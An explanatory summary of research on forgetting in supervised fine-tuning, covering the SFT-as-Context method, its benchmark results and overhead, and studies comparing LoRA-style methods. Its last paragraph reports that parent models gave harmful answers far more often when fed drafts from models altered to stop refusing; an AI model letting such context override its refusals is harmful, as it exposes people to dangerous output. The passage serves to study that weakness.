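Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, leave the original model unchanged. The fine-tuned model first answers a request. The original model, which they call the parent, then receives the request and that answer, with instructions to treat the answer as helpful unless it contains concrete errors. The parent writes the final reply.

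They tested 19 pairs of models fine-tuned for mathematics, coding or estimating the nutrients in a meal. The parents were already instruction-tuned, so the experiment concerns forgetting in a later specialisation. These are some of the average scores, in per cent:

| Test | Parent | Fine-tuned | SFT-as-Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 11.3 | 56.0 | 53.8 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 20.1 | 55.5 | 53.4 |
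| Instruction following, mathematics models | 71.3 | 52.7 | 69.8 |
| Questions about a conversation, coding models | 95.9 | 62.2 | 93.1 |
| Answering in the user's language, nutrition models | 77.3 | 1.9 | 73.7 |
| Recognising requests unrelated to food | 98.8 | 22.6 | 98.0 |

SFT lowered general abilities by an average of 33.2 points. SFT-as-Context recovered 94.2 per cent of that loss and kept 92.0 per cent of the gains from fine-tuning. Without the last two rows of the table, the average loss from SFT falls to 23.7 points. The nutrition models had trained on English meal descriptions for ten passes, and they failed by replying in English or inventing nutrients for requests that mentioned no food. Much of this damage may therefore be a strong habit rather than a loss of knowledge.

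SFT-as-Context can also do more than choose between the two models' answers. On mathematics problems with formatting rules, the parent model met both the mathematical and formatting requirements 21.1 per cent of the time, and the fine-tuned model 15.1 per cent. Always picking the better of their two replies would have given 27.2 per cent, while SFT-as-Context reached 30.7 per cent.

This method requires a second model and a second round of generation. Tang's team call the overhead modest because, for mathematics and coding, the parent's reply added at most 13 per cent to the fine-tuned model's token count. For English meal descriptions, however, the reply was about twice as long as the fine-tuned model's answer. The overhead also looks larger relative to the parent's reply. On the instruction-following test, the mathematics models generated an average of 7,469 tokens before the parent generated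 its 972. Token counts also leave out the memory needed for two sets of weights. LoRA could reduce that memory, because a server can keep one copy of the original weights and switch the adapter on only for the first answer.

### Why distance in weights is a poor guide

In Shenfeld and colleagues' toy experiment, total weight change predicted forgetting far less well than drift did. More refined measures of weight change have the same weakness. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (Li, Lu and Liu, 2026) compared LoRA with five related methods, two of which try to preserve the geometry of the original matrices by rotating them. Ordinary LoRA also left that geometry almost unchanged, and closer preservation did not reliably predict less forgetting. LoRA limited forgetting most consistently, while PiSSA, which starts its adapter from the strongest components of each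 matrix, often led to more forgetting.

The three researchers then restored different components of the fine-tuned matrices to their original state. Restoring the strongest components reduced forgetting most on average, even in some cases where it changed the weights less than restoring other components did.

SFT-as-Context leaves the parent's weights unchanged but can still change its behaviour a great deal. Tang and colleagues tried the method with models that had been altered to stop refusing requests. The parents gave harmful answers to 17 per cent of a set of harmful requests on their own, and to 62 per cent with the altered models' answers in their context.
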